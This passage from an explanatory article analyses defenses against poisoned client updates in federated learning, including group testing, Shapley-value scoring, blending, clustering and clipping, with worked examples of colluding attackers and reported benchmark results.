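| Server knows the attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

The threshold version nearly stopped the first attack but reduced accuracy somewhat because it also removed honest clients. In the second attack, the geometric median, a robust average that does not identify attackers, did slightly better than either version. The server had some help in the first attack because its test specifically measured how well each group model recognized horses, the affected label. Xhemrishi and colleagues say that a server could find the affected label by monitoring all labels.

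Honest clients with unusual data caused more errors. On skin lesion images, which differed between clients, the test misjudged about 20% of groups in the targeted attack, compared with 9% on CIFAR-10. Some of these groups had no attackers but included honest clients whose data made the model worse. Removing such clients sometimes helped. With five attackers shifting labels, however, the threshold version reached only 50.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 55.5% for the version that estimates the number of attackers.

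Group tests also reveal more about clients than full secure aggregation does. With groups of four in this design, clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation with only four participants. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FedGT, point out that exposing these smaller groups makes it easier to trace information to a client. Larger groups would protect privacy better but make attackers harder to identify.

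### Opposed attackers in the same group

Near-identical attackers can't easily hide one another in a group test, since a group with two of them usually does worse than a group with one. Opposed attackers may be able to, because their updates can cancel. FedGT's threat model allows collusion, but its experiments used only mislabeled data, with all attackers mislabeling in the same way. The results below for opposed attackers are therefore calculated rather than measured.

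Suppose the cancelling pair from earlier, at +9 and −7, is in a group of four with two honest clients at +1. The group's mean is still 1, the best value, so the group looks clean. A good design assigns the two attackers to different sets of groups, so each also appears in some group without the other. Overlapping groups therefore show that something is wrong, but the server may still identify the wrong client as the attacker.

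Take nine clients, A to I, in four groups. A sends +9, B sends −7, and the rest are honest:

| Group | Mean | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | Clean |
| A, E, F, G | 3 | 2 | Hostile |
| B, E, H, I | −1 | 2 | Hostile |
| F, G, H, I | 1 | 0 | Clean |

The two clean groups clear everyone but E, who is in both hostile groups. If the server trusts the tests, it concludes that E is the attacker. FedGT's decoder allows for test errors but reaches the same conclusion. If one client in nine is hostile and 5% of tests are wrong, "only E is hostile" is 152 times as likely as "only A and B are hostile". The server therefore rejects E, who is honest, and keeps the attackers, A and B.

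*Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) studies a related problem in which a test is positive only if the group contains a defective item and no "inhibitor", an item that suppresses the result. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines designs that identify a limited number of defective items despite a limited number of inhibitors. These designs don't transfer directly, because an inhibitor makes any test that includes it negative, while a colluding attacker hides only partners whose updates cancel its own and is harmful without them.

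Knowing that attackers' updates may cancel would not settle the nine-client case, because the four results could come from A and B together or from E alone. The group means rule out E alone if every client sends the same update to all its groups, since E would have had to send +9 to one group and −7 to the other to produce means of 3 and −1. FedGT's server can see direction in the group models, but it loses that information when it reduces each group to clean or hostile.

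Changing the groups over time can also help. In *SMTFL* (2025), the server gives all members of a group the same score, based on how their combined update affects the model, and can later spread those members across different groups to narrow down who is responsible. Suppose the server randomly divides the same nine clients into three groups of three each round. A and B land in different groups 75% of the time, which makes both groups look bad, while each honest client lands in a bad group only about 43% of the time. Over 20 rounds, A and B would each be in a bad group about 15 times and an honest client about nine times, so the attackers would gradually stand out.

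This works only if the attackers keep sending the same updates. An attacker who knows its group can send an honest update whenever its partner isn't in it. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest sharing the group assignments with clients for transparency, which would give attackers that information. They also ran the group test in only one training round, to show what the weakest version of FedGT could do. Clients with permanently mislabeled data can't avoid this test, but attackers who write their own updates could behave honestly in that round and attack afterward. Testing every round would prevent this but require more communication.

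Regrouping helps because each client is judged by its results in many different groups. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) develops this idea with a measure called the Shapley value.

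## Averaging a client's effect over many coalitions

The Shapley value of a client is its average effect over all the coalitions (subsets of the other clients) it could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of partners earns together. A leave-one-out score uses only the coalition that contains all the other clients.

### How the Shapley value works

Let N be the number of clients, and let v(S) be the value of the model that the server gets from coalition S, such as its accuracy or minus its loss. The Shapley value of client i is

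φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (N · C(N−1, |S|)),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of clients in S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that the other clients can form.

The weights are easier to understand as an average over orders of arrival. Suppose the clients arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in value when it arrives. A client is equally likely to arrive in any of the N positions, which gives the factor 1/N. At each position, every possible set of earlier arrivals is equally likely, which gives the factor 1/C(N−1, |S|). With ten clients, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10 and each of the 126 coalitions of four has a weight of 1/1,260. The coalition of all nine others also has a weight of 1/10, so the leave-one-out score has a weight of one tenth in the Shapley value.

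For example, suppose a parameter starts at 0, its best value is 1, and two clients send updates of 3 and −1. If a model's value is minus its loss, the starting model has value −0.5. Either update alone leaves the parameter 2 away from its best value, which gives the model value −2. Together the updates average to 1, which gives it value 0. The client that joins first therefore changes the value by −1.5 and the one that joins second changes it by +2, so each has a Shapley value of +0.25. Each has a leave-one-out score of +2.

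The two Shapley values add up to 0.5 because Shapley values always sum to the total gain over the starting model. Clients with the same effect on every coalition get the same value, and a client that has no effect on any coalition gets zero. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that only the Shapley value has these three properties and additivity. Additivity means that if v is the sum of two measures, a client's value is the sum of its values under each.

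### Cost and sampling

Ten clients can form 1,024 coalitions, 20 can form about a million, and 100 can form about 10³⁰. The original approach trains a separate model for each coalition. A faster version reuses the updates that clients have already sent. In each round, it combines these updates for each coalition and scores the result, then it averages the scores over the rounds. It seems to rank clients much as full retraining does. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the two methods for nine clients, and the correlation between the rankings was above 0.96 on all four of their datasets, where 1 means identical rankings.

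The number of evaluations still doubles with each extra client, so servers usually average over a sample of the orders in which clients could join. With 100 clients, one order takes about 100 evaluations, roughly as many as a whole round of LFR, so 200 orders take about 20,000.

Several techniques reduce the number of orders needed. The server can pair each random order with its reverse, so that a client that comes early in one comes late in the other and their errors partly cancel. It can also use stratified sampling, which draws a set number of orders for each position a client can take. GTG-Shapley, an approximation that Pejo and colleagues describe, skips rounds in which the model barely improves and stops evaluating an order once adding more clients makes little difference. It also chooses orders so that every client appears equally often near the front.

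### Rejecting clients by Shapley value

FedSV, the defense of Otmani and colleagues, uses estimated Shapley values to decide which clients to reject. In each round, the server estimates every client's value from paired and stratified orders and combines it with the client's earlier score. It then sorts the clients by score and finds the best split into two clusters. If two clusters fit the scores sufficiently better than one, the server aggregates only the higher-scoring cluster; otherwise, it aggregates all clients.

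Unlike LFR, FedSV doesn't need to know the number of attackers. The server rejects the lower of two clusters if two clusters fit better than one by at least a given margin, which Otmani and colleagues set to zero in their experiments. Two clusters always fit at least as well as one, so with a margin of zero the server always rejects the lower cluster, even in a round without attackers.

The FedSV paper reports tests on MNIST with 20 clients, of which four to ten were hostile. Each client had images of only three digits, and all clients took part in every round. The attacks were random noise, backdoors and sign flipping, in which an attacker reverses the sign of its model's weights. The paper gives detailed results only for sign flipping, the most damaging of the three, and describes the results for the others as qualitatively similar.

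With 40% of the clients hostile, FedSV's loss was close to that of plain averaging without attackers. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, did about as well when given the number of attackers, but the median did not converge within 100 rounds. With half the clients hostile, only FedSV worked. Otmani and colleagues counted a defense as successful if it kept at least 80% of the accuracy reached without attackers, and FedSV met that standard in all 20 runs.

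FedSV can withstand so many attackers because it scores clients on test data instead of comparing them with the majority. But clients that flip the signs of their weights all push the model the same way, away from what honest training would produce. A leave-one-out test can also handle such attackers, at least when the server takes the mean, but Otmani and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Their results therefore don't show how much averaging over coalitions adds, or whether it helps against updates that cancel.

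### The ten-client example with Shapley values

In the ten-client example, seven honest clients send +1, one attacker sends +9 and two send −6. The server can calculate the value of a coalition in two ways. It can average the updates of the coalition's members, as if nobody else had taken part, or it can give each update the fixed weight of 1/10 that it has in the full average, as if the absent clients had sent zero. Both methods give the same model when all ten clients are present, but they lead to very different Shapley values:

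| Client | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value, re-averaged | Shapley value, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | +0.04 | +1.19 | +0.08 |
| The +9 attacker | +1.03 | −2.28 | +0.72 |
| Each −6 attacker | −0.17 | −2.87 | −0.48 |

With re-averaging, the three attackers score lowest, so a server that rejects the three lowest-scoring clients removes only the attackers, and the loss falls from 0.18 to zero. With fixed weights, the +9 attacker ranks first, as it does in the leave-one-out test, and rejecting the three lowest-scoring clients raises the loss to 0.653, as LFR does. Splitting the scores into two clusters, as FedSV does, removes only the two −6 attackers and leaves a loss of 0.5.

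The +9 attacker's score under re-averaging depends on the coalition in which it is the only client. If it arrives first, the model moves from 0 to 9 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 32, a change in value of −31.5. If it arrives second, its average effect is −0.81. From the third position on, its average effect is between +0.91 and +1.38, because by then it often offsets a −6 attacker. Its average over the last nine positions is about +0.97, so it would look helpful if the first position were left out. Each −6 attacker has a negative average effect in every position.

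A server that samples orders could therefore miss the +9 attacker. This attacker has a 35% chance of never coming first in ten random orders, and its expected score is then positive. Stratified sampling, which FedSV uses, avoids this problem if it covers every position.

With fixed weights, the +9 attacker alone only moves the model to 0.9, which is almost perfect. In fact, every client's score is then proportional to its update. Let a be a client's update divided by ten, and let A be the sum of these shares for the clients that arrived earlier. When the client arrives, the value changes by

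a(1 − A) − a²/2.

The ten shares add up to 0.4. On average, half of the other clients' total arrives before a given client, so the average of A is (0.4 − a)/2. Substituting this cancels the a² terms and leaves 0.8a. A client therefore scores well with a large update in the direction the model needs to move, even if that update would overshoot badly on its own. The averaging over coalitions is exact here, but the +9 update does not appear at full size in any coalition.

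### When rejecting by Shapley value does harm

Fixed weights can be worse than a leave-one-out test. When the two attackers' updates of +9 and −7 cancel completely and eight honest clients send +1, the loss is 0. LFR with c = 2 rejects two honest clients, and the loss stays at 0. The fixed-weight Shapley values are +0.45 for the +9 attacker, +0.05 for each honest client and −0.35 for the −7 attacker. Rejecting the two lowest-scoring clients removes the −7 attacker but keeps the +9 attacker, so the mean rises to 2 and the loss to 0.5. With re-averaging, both attackers score −3.41 and each honest client scores about +0.92, so the server would reject both attackers.

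But re-averaging can also go wrong. In the earlier example with eight honest clients at 0.75, two at 3 and a best value of 1, LFR raised the loss by rejecting the two unusual clients. Re-averaged Shapley values lead to the same mistake. They are −0.23 for each unusual client and +0.12 for each of the others, mainly because an update of 3 raises the loss when it is alone or in a small coalition. Fixed weights do better here, giving each unusual client +0.12 and each of the others +0.03.

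The Shapley value accounts for all interactions between clients, as Witt and colleagues say, but it averages them into one number per client. The server can't use these numbers to predict what will happen if it removes two particular clients together, and leave-one-out scores have the same problem. The Shapley value divides credit among clients, and its definition doesn't guarantee that removing those with the lowest values will improve the model.

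### Two scores for secure aggregation

Computing the value of every coalition requires individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that don't require the server to see them. Client i can build the leave-one-out model M − Uᵢ and a second model, M₀ + Uᵢ, which adds only its own share of the combined update to M₀, the model before the round. The clients evaluate these models on a common test set and report the differences in value.

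Their Fair-Private score starts from the average of two effects:

½[(v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)) + (v(M₀ + Uᵢ) − v(M₀))].

The first difference is the leave-one-out score. The second, called "include-one-in", is the effect of adding the client alone to the starting model. The server then rescales the scores so that they sum to the final model's value. Clients still evaluate themselves, as with leave-one-out scores.

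Their Everybody-Else score removes this self-evaluation. Each client j reports v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ) and v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀), which both measure the contribution of everyone but j. A client's score combines the reports of all the other clients and then goes through the same kind of rescaling. With three clients A, B and C, for example, B's report measures A and C together, and C's measures A and B together. Only A is in both groups, so the combined result should mostly reflect A.

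Some of the credit for the other clients also reaches A. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 and C contributes 2. A still gets a score of 0.75, and by the same formula B gets 1 and C gets 1.25. The ranking is right, but the differences are only a quarter of their true size. The researchers accept this because clients can't raise their scores simply by overstating their own results. A client can still lower others' scores with false reports, and the researchers suggest countering this by taking a median of the reports or screening for anomalies.

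They tested both scores on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, showing skin lesions, brain scans and tissue samples. With nine clients whose data differed, they compared each score's ranking with a ranking by Shapley values calculated from the updates in each round:

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
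| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Fair-Private's advantage over leave-one-out grew with the number of clients. On CIFAR-10, leave-one-out's rank correlation, averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.79 with six clients to 0.43 with 15, while Fair-Private's fell only from 0.95 to 0.87.

They also tested whether the scores could detect an attacker. Eight of nine clients were honest and had similar data, while the ninth trained on wrong labels. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10 and on the skin lesions, they counted how often the attacker got the lowest score. Both new scores did better than leave-one-out and came close to the Shapley value computed from each round's updates. The test had only one attacker, so it could not include attackers whose updates cancel each other.

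### The new scores and opposed attackers

Both scores use fixed weights because a client can remove its own share from M but can't see the other updates to average them again. In the ten-client example, Fair-Private gives the same values as the fixed-weight Shapley calculation before rescaling. For the +9 attacker, the leave-one-out effect is +0.945 and the include-one-in effect is +0.495, which average to +0.72. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic, so a client's effect changes linearly with the sum of the earlier shares. The average of its effects when it arrives first and last therefore equals its average over all orders.

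Rescaling doesn't change these numbers if the server measures value as the reduction in loss since the start of the round. If the server uses minus the loss instead, the final model has a value of −0.18, so rescaling reverses every sign and gives the −6 attackers the highest scores.

When value is measured as the reduction in loss, Everybody-Else gives a score of about 0.041 to the +9 attacker, 0.033 to each honest client and 0.026 to each −6 attacker. If the server shared 900 dollars in proportion to these scores, they would get about 114, 92 and 72 dollars. All three attackers would be paid, and the +9 attacker would earn more than any honest client. Under Fair-Private, if the server paid only for positive scores, the +9 attacker would get about 506 dollars, each honest client about 56, and the −6 attackers nothing.

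These calculations do not refute Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, who explicitly exclude collusion and fake clients. They assume that all clients want a good model and so train honestly, acting selfishly only when they report scores. That assumption may be reasonable for a few hospitals that know one another, but an operator who expects colluding attackers can't rely on either score to find them.

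### How stable the scores are

Shapley values also depend on the server's aggregation rule, even when every client is honest. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) compared eight rules in more than 20,000 training runs on four image datasets, with three or five clients. They re-averaged the updates within each coalition, summed the scores over the rounds with more weight on early ones, and converted each client's total into a share of the reward.

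Switching from one rule to another changed a client's share by as much as 50% of the total reward. Even rules that often agreed with federated averaging sometimes differed from it by up to 30%. These large gaps appeared whether the clients had similar or very different amounts of data.

Geimer and colleagues also compared the shares with the size of each client's dataset, which they treated as the correct basis for payment. Krum did worst by far. On CIFAR-10, with very unequal datasets and little local training, the largest client error averaged about 36 percentage points under Krum, compared with 13 under federated averaging. By their measure of overall error, paying every client equally would have been better than using Krum's scores.

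Some argue that the aggregation rule shouldn't affect a client's contribution if the data, the type of model and the training goal stay the same. This is debatable, since Krum builds each round's model from a single update, so a client's effect on the model does depend on the rule. That dependence is still a practical problem for businesses that have to agree on a rule before they know how much they will earn under it.

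Pejo and colleagues found weaker evidence of this instability. They trained five clients on CIFAR-10 and compared federated averaging with four other aggregation rules, including Krum and Zeno. They found few statistically significant differences in the GTG-Shapley scores, but their tests could easily have missed some because each setting had only ten runs and the scores varied a lot between runs.

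The same experiments cast doubt on GTG-Shapley for detecting attackers. When one client trained on wrong labels, it received 19.2% of the total score under federated averaging, while the honest clients received between 19.1% and 22.2%. Under Zeno, it received 21.0%, the highest share of the five. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the scores were almost useless for identifying the hostile client. The detection test of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues had a different result, perhaps because GTG-Shapley skips many coalitions or because the models and training differed.

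Pejo and colleagues also showed that dishonest clients can manipulate contribution scores, including both leave-one-out scores and approximate Shapley values.

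## Judging updates separately, comparing them and limiting their size

Leave-one-out and Shapley scores both depend on what the other clients send, so colluding attackers can influence each other's scores. A server can instead score each update separately, compare the updates for signs of collusion, or limit how far any one update can move the model.

### Scoring each update alone

The simplest stand-alone test applies one update at full weight to the current model and measures the validation loss. In the ten-client example, the +9 update alone gives a loss of 32, each −6 update gives 24.5, and each honest update gives 0. A server that rejects the three clients with the highest losses removes the three attackers, and the combined model's loss falls from 0.18 to 0. The test must use full weight because the +9 update looks helpful when the server adds only a tenth of it, as an include-one-in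 score does.

Attackers can't improve their stand-alone scores by sending updates that cancel, and doing so can expose them. In an earlier example, two attackers sent (9, 5) and (−7, 5), which cancelled in the first parameter, the only one that affected the validation loss. When the server tests each update alone, each has a validation loss of 32. If both attackers had sent (1, 5), each update would have had a loss of 0 and passed.

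The drawback is that honest clients with unusual data can look bad when each update is judged alone. Suppose a model has two parameters that start at 0 and whose best values are both 1. Four honest clients send (2, 0) and four send (0, 2), because each has data about only half of the task. The average of these eight updates gives the best model, but each update alone has a loss of 1, the same as the starting model. Now add two attackers that send (1, −0.3). Each has a loss of 0.845 alone, so a server that rejects the two updates with the highest loss rejects two honest ones. If it rejects one (2, 0) and one (0, 2), the loss of the averaged model rises from 0.034 to 0.053. LFR would do better here, because the two attackers have the highest loss impact and removing them brings the loss to 0.

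### Blending similar updates in FLShield

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, try to reduce this problem by testing mixtures of similar updates. One version of their defense groups the updates into clusters and tests the average of each cluster. The other builds one blend per client:

blend = (1 − τ) × the client's update + τ × a weighted average of the others.

The weights depend on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. FLShield sets negative similarities to zero, so opposed updates never enter the same blend. It also divides each weight by the length of the update, so a large update can't dominate. τ is 0.75 by default.

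In the ten-client example, only the seven honest updates point the same way as +9, so the +9 client's blend is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, with a loss of 2. An honest client's blend is about 1.11 because it includes a little of the +9 update, and its loss is about 0.006. The −6 attackers blend only with each other, so their loss stays at 24.5. FLShield keeps the best half of the blends, here five honest ones, and averages those clients' original updates. The loss falls to 0, although two honest clients are left out of the round.

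The server uses randomly chosen clients as validators, so it needs no validation data of its own. For each class, such as cars or birds, a validator reports how much the blend lowers the loss compared with the previous global model. The server averages these reports and ranks each blend by its worst class, because a targeted attack may damage only one class and an average over classes would partly hide the damage. Scoring by class also makes honest validators agree more closely when their data differ.

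Kabir and colleagues made 40% of the clients hostile in their main tests. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a label attack that turned cars into trucks, a backdoor, and an untargeted attack in which hostile clients sent the reverse of the average honest update:

| Defense | Cars recognized, label attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 66.3% | 15.3% |
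| Geometric median | 52.8% | 6.1% | 80.4% |
| FLShield, clusters | 81.1% | 1.7% | 80.8% |
| FLShield, blends | 83.6% | 1.7% | 80.8% |
| Server knows the attackers | 83.6% | 2.8% | 79.1% |

FLShield's main advantage was against the label attack. Against the untargeted attack, the geometric median did about as well without any validators. None of the attacks tested used updates that cancel one another. The backdoor attackers divided their work, each training on one of four parts of the trigger pattern, but the parts reinforced one another.

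The defense failed in these experiments when validators tested the raw updates without blending (τ = 0). Kabir and colleagues attribute this to how poorly a model trained on one client's data generalizes. Loss also worked much better than accuracy. The server accepted 26% of the hostile blends when validators reported changes in accuracy, and none when they reported changes in loss. This fits the earlier finding that LFR generally did better than ERR.

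### When validators lie

Hostile clients can also become validators and send false reports, so FLShield discards reports that differ too much from the rest before ranking the blends. Kabir and colleagues tested two attacks on this step. In one, the hostile validators optimized their reports to look normal while promoting hostile blends. In the other, they started from truthful reports and changed them as little as possible.

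The version with blends still caught every hostile update. The cluster version did worse only against the minimal changes combined with a backdoor, where it caught 90% of hostile updates instead of all of them and backdoor success rose from 1.7% to 2.5%. Without the filter, the version with blends caught only 10% of hostile updates in the label attack.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests each client's model alone on other clients' private data. Several computers calculate on encrypted pieces of the models and data, so none has access to either in full. A client's score is the accuracy of its model minus that of the previous global model. If 10 of 100 clients may be hostile, the system checks each model on data from 21 clients, discards the five highest and five lowest scores, and averages the other 11. A random group of 21 would contain about two hostile clients, so discarding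 the extremes usually removes their false scores.

Choi and colleagues allowed hostile validators to give every attacker the highest possible score and every honest client the lowest. They proved that no other false scores could help the attackers more. Their experiments therefore give a conservative estimate of how well the system resists dishonest validators.

### Looking for excessive similarity

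Some defenses look for collusion without measuring loss. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* presents FPD, which rejects any update whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8. The reasoning is that honest clients train on different data, so their updates should never be that similar. On CIFAR-10, when 30% of clients colluded by sending nearly identical updates, removing this filter lowered FPD's accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%.

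The honest updates in the ten-client example are identical, so the example needs a small change before this test makes sense. Each update gets an extra random part of length 1 in other parameters, at right angles to the other updates' extra parts. Two honest updates then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and an honest update and the +9 update have 0.70. The two −6 updates have 0.97, so the server rejects them. But the +9 update has a similarity of −0.98 to each of them, so the test doesn't link it to them. The server keeps it with the seven honest updates, and the mean update to the original parameter rises to 2. The loss from that parameter goes from 0.18 to 0.5, so the similarity test amplifies the attack much as LFR does.

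FPD has other steps that would limit this damage. For example, it scales all updates to the same length, so the +9 attacker would lose most of its advantage. A server could also flag pairs with a similarity below −0.8, which would connect all three attackers. But the attackers could avoid both thresholds by adding more noise. If each attacker's random part had length 4, the two −6 updates would have a similarity of 0.69 to each other, and the +9 update would have a similarity of −0.76 to each of them.

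Sorting the updates into two clusters has the same weakness. K-means, a standard clustering method, groups updates so that their squared distances to the cluster centers are small. The best split of the original ten updates puts the −6 attackers in one cluster and everyone else in the other. A server that discards the smaller cluster again keeps the +9 attacker and ends with a loss of 0.5.

### Finding several groups with FedCut

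Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedCut*, address this problem by letting the data determine the number of groups. The server treats clients as points in a network and gives each pair a link of strength

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between their updates and σ controls how quickly the strength falls with distance. It puts these strengths in a matrix, rescales them to adjust for clients with stronger links overall, and calculates the matrix's eigenvalues. If the clients form clearly separate groups, there is one eigenvalue close to 1 for each group, followed by a large drop. The server uses the position of the drop as the number of groups, sorts the clients accordingly, and keeps only the largest group. It also averages the matrices over rounds, so a client's past behavior counts.

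With σ = 1, the original ten updates have links of strength 1 within each group and almost 0 between groups. Three eigenvalues are close to 1 and seven are close to 0, so the server finds groups of seven, two and one. It keeps the seven honest clients, and the loss is 0. FedCut doesn't need to connect the +9 attacker to the −6 attackers, because it rejects everyone outside the largest group.

Gu and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which colluders pushed in opposite directions. Ten honest updates were centered on 0.1, four hostile ones on −2 and another four hostile ones on +4. They counted a defense as successful if its output pointed in broadly the same direction as the average honest update. FedCut succeeded in 99.6% of runs, the median in 89.3% and k-means in 3.5%.

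The centers of these groups suggest why k-means failed. The mean of all 18 updates is 0.5, which has the right sign. With two clusters, k-means discards the four attackers at +4 but keeps the four at −2 with the honest clients, which moves the mean to −0.5. If the best value is 0.1, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Gu and colleagues did not test LFR, but on these numbers with c = 8 it would reject the four attackers at +4 and four honest clients, raising the loss to 0.35. The simulation did not involve training any models, but it is a direct example of a defense that does harm by removing only one of two opposed groups of attackers.

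Gu and colleagues ran full training with 100 clients, 30 of them attackers split into two to five groups. On MNIST, with data spread unevenly across clients, FedCut's accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 92.1%, Krum's was about 89%, and k-means reached only 31% to 54%. On CIFAR-10, with similar data across clients and four groups of attackers, FedCut reached 67.0%, Krum 63.3%, and both k-means and the median about 10%, which is no better than guessing. These experiments varied the number of groups but did not separately vary how much the attackers' updates cancelled.

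FedCut needs honest clients to form the largest group. If 70 honest clients split into three groups of similar size because their data differed, 30 attackers who sent similar updates would be the largest group. Gu and colleagues found that uneven data lowered FedCut's accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the honest clients in their tests probably did not split this way. Like LFR, FedCut requires access to individual updates.

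### Limiting the size of updates

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, the updates in the ten-client example become eight of +1 and two of −1. Their mean is 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.08. If the server then runs LFR with c = 3, it rejects both −1 updates and one of the +1 updates, which reduces the loss to 0. The attacker that sent +9 may still be among the remaining clients, but its clipped update is the same as an honest one.

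This works so well because the limit equals the best value, so no attacker can pull the parameter too high. A looser limit still allows cancellation. With a limit of 3, the attackers could send +3, −1 and −1, which gives a mean of 0.8 and a loss of 0.02. LFR would still amplify the attack by rejecting both −1 attackers and one honest client, but the loss would rise only to 0.041, far below the 0.653 in the original example.

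For the original ten updates, the median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end all give exactly 1. Even if the honest updates are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5, the median is about 0.917 and the loss about 0.003. Robust aggregation handles large opposed outliers easily, because the median depends on how many updates lie on each side, not how far away they are.

Size limits can exclude honest clients when the data change. Choi and colleagues started with clients that had handwritten digits, then added clients with photographs of house numbers. The new clients' updates were much larger, so defenses with limits based on the old data rejected all of those updates. SLVR normally combines its accuracy test with a size limit, but the researchers turned the limit off for this experiment. The accuracy test alone let the model learn from the new clients, because those clients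 also supplied validation data.

Limits on size are also weak protection against attackers who stay within them. Choi and colleagues tested attacks tailored to each defense on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients hostile. A size limit based on the median update length left the model with 21.8% accuracy, while SLVR's combination of size and accuracy tests kept it at 73.3%. On MNIST, the two accuracies were closer, at 88.3% and 97.4%.

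### Small deviations in many parameters

An attacker can do a lot of harm to a model with many parameters without standing out in any of them. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest clients' updates to each parameter have a standard deviation of 0.01. An honest update is typically at a distance of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from the average honest update. An attacker's update that differs from that average by 0.01 in every parameter is also at a distance of 10, so neither its size nor its distance from the average looks unusual.

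If 20 of 100 clients send this same update, they move the mean by 2. Random differences among the 80 honest clients would move their average by only about 1.1, in a direction that changes from round to round, while the attackers can push the same way every time. The median limits the effect of outliers, but these attackers aren't outliers, and the median does worse than the mean here. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the attackers move the median of each parameter by about 0.32 standard deviations, or 3.2 over the whole model.

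The "A Little Is Enough" attack uses this idea. The FPD experiments compared FPD with LFR against this attack on CIFAR-10, with 15 of 50 clients hostile. Here q measures how uneven the clients' data are, and 0.1 means they are evenly mixed:

| q | Plain averaging, no attack | LFR under attack | FPD under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 45.0% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 71.9% | 33.5% | 71.6% |
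| 0.9 | 61.8% | 10.0% | 60.3% |

LFR worked well when clients had similar data, so validation loss can detect small deviations in that case. It became much less effective as the data became more uneven, probably because it rejected honest clients with unusual data. Its accuracy also fell with more attackers. At q = 0.5, it dropped from 72.7% when 10% of clients were hostile to 10% when 40% were hostile.

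These attackers all pushed in the same direction. In a further test, half of them used the small-deviation attack and the other half trained on wrong labels. LFR reached 59.1% accuracy, between its results against each attack alone. The two halves did not plan their updates to cancel, so this does not test the ten-client result.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) combines two of the ideas above. It gives an update a high score if it is fairly close to many others, but lowers the score if its nearest neighbors are almost identical to it. It then discards the lowest-scoring clients, as many as the server expects to be hostile, and takes a weighted average of the rest. In the ten-client example with random parts of length 1, every honest client scores about 0.088 and every attacker less than 0.005, so the server rejects all three attackers. The +9 attacker has no near-identical neighbor,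 but it scores low because it is far from every other client.

Ergisi and colleagues tested PRODIGY on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data and three hostile clients out of ten. When clients took ten local training steps per round, without momentum (a running average of past updates), the small-deviation attack reduced accuracy to 11.7% with the median, 14.1% with Krum and 23.7% with a form of clipping. All three defenses included an added step that first averages each update with its neighbors. PRODIGY kept accuracy at 66.1%, compared with 74.7% without an attack.

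PRODIGY did worse against attackers who reversed their updates. With the same uneven data but momentum added, it reached 46.7% accuracy, while the plain mean reached 64.0%. Honest updates were sometimes further from one another than from hostile ones, so PRODIGY could reject the wrong clients.

In a newer approach by Shome and Eiers, the server compresses and decompresses each update, then measures properties such as the reconstruction error and the compressed size. Clients whose results differ from those of the majority get less weight in a weighted median. This might also detect attackers whose updates point in opposite directions, which a similarity test can't group together. If the compressor treats positive and negative values alike, two large opposed updates should produce similar measurements.

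Shome and Eiers tested their method with nine hostile clients out of 25 and similar data across clients. It had the highest accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the other 11. They argue that an attack too weak to detect clearly is less likely to do much damage. That is plausible when honest clients send similar updates, as in their tests. When data differ more between clients, honest updates vary more, so an attacker can deviate further before it stands out.
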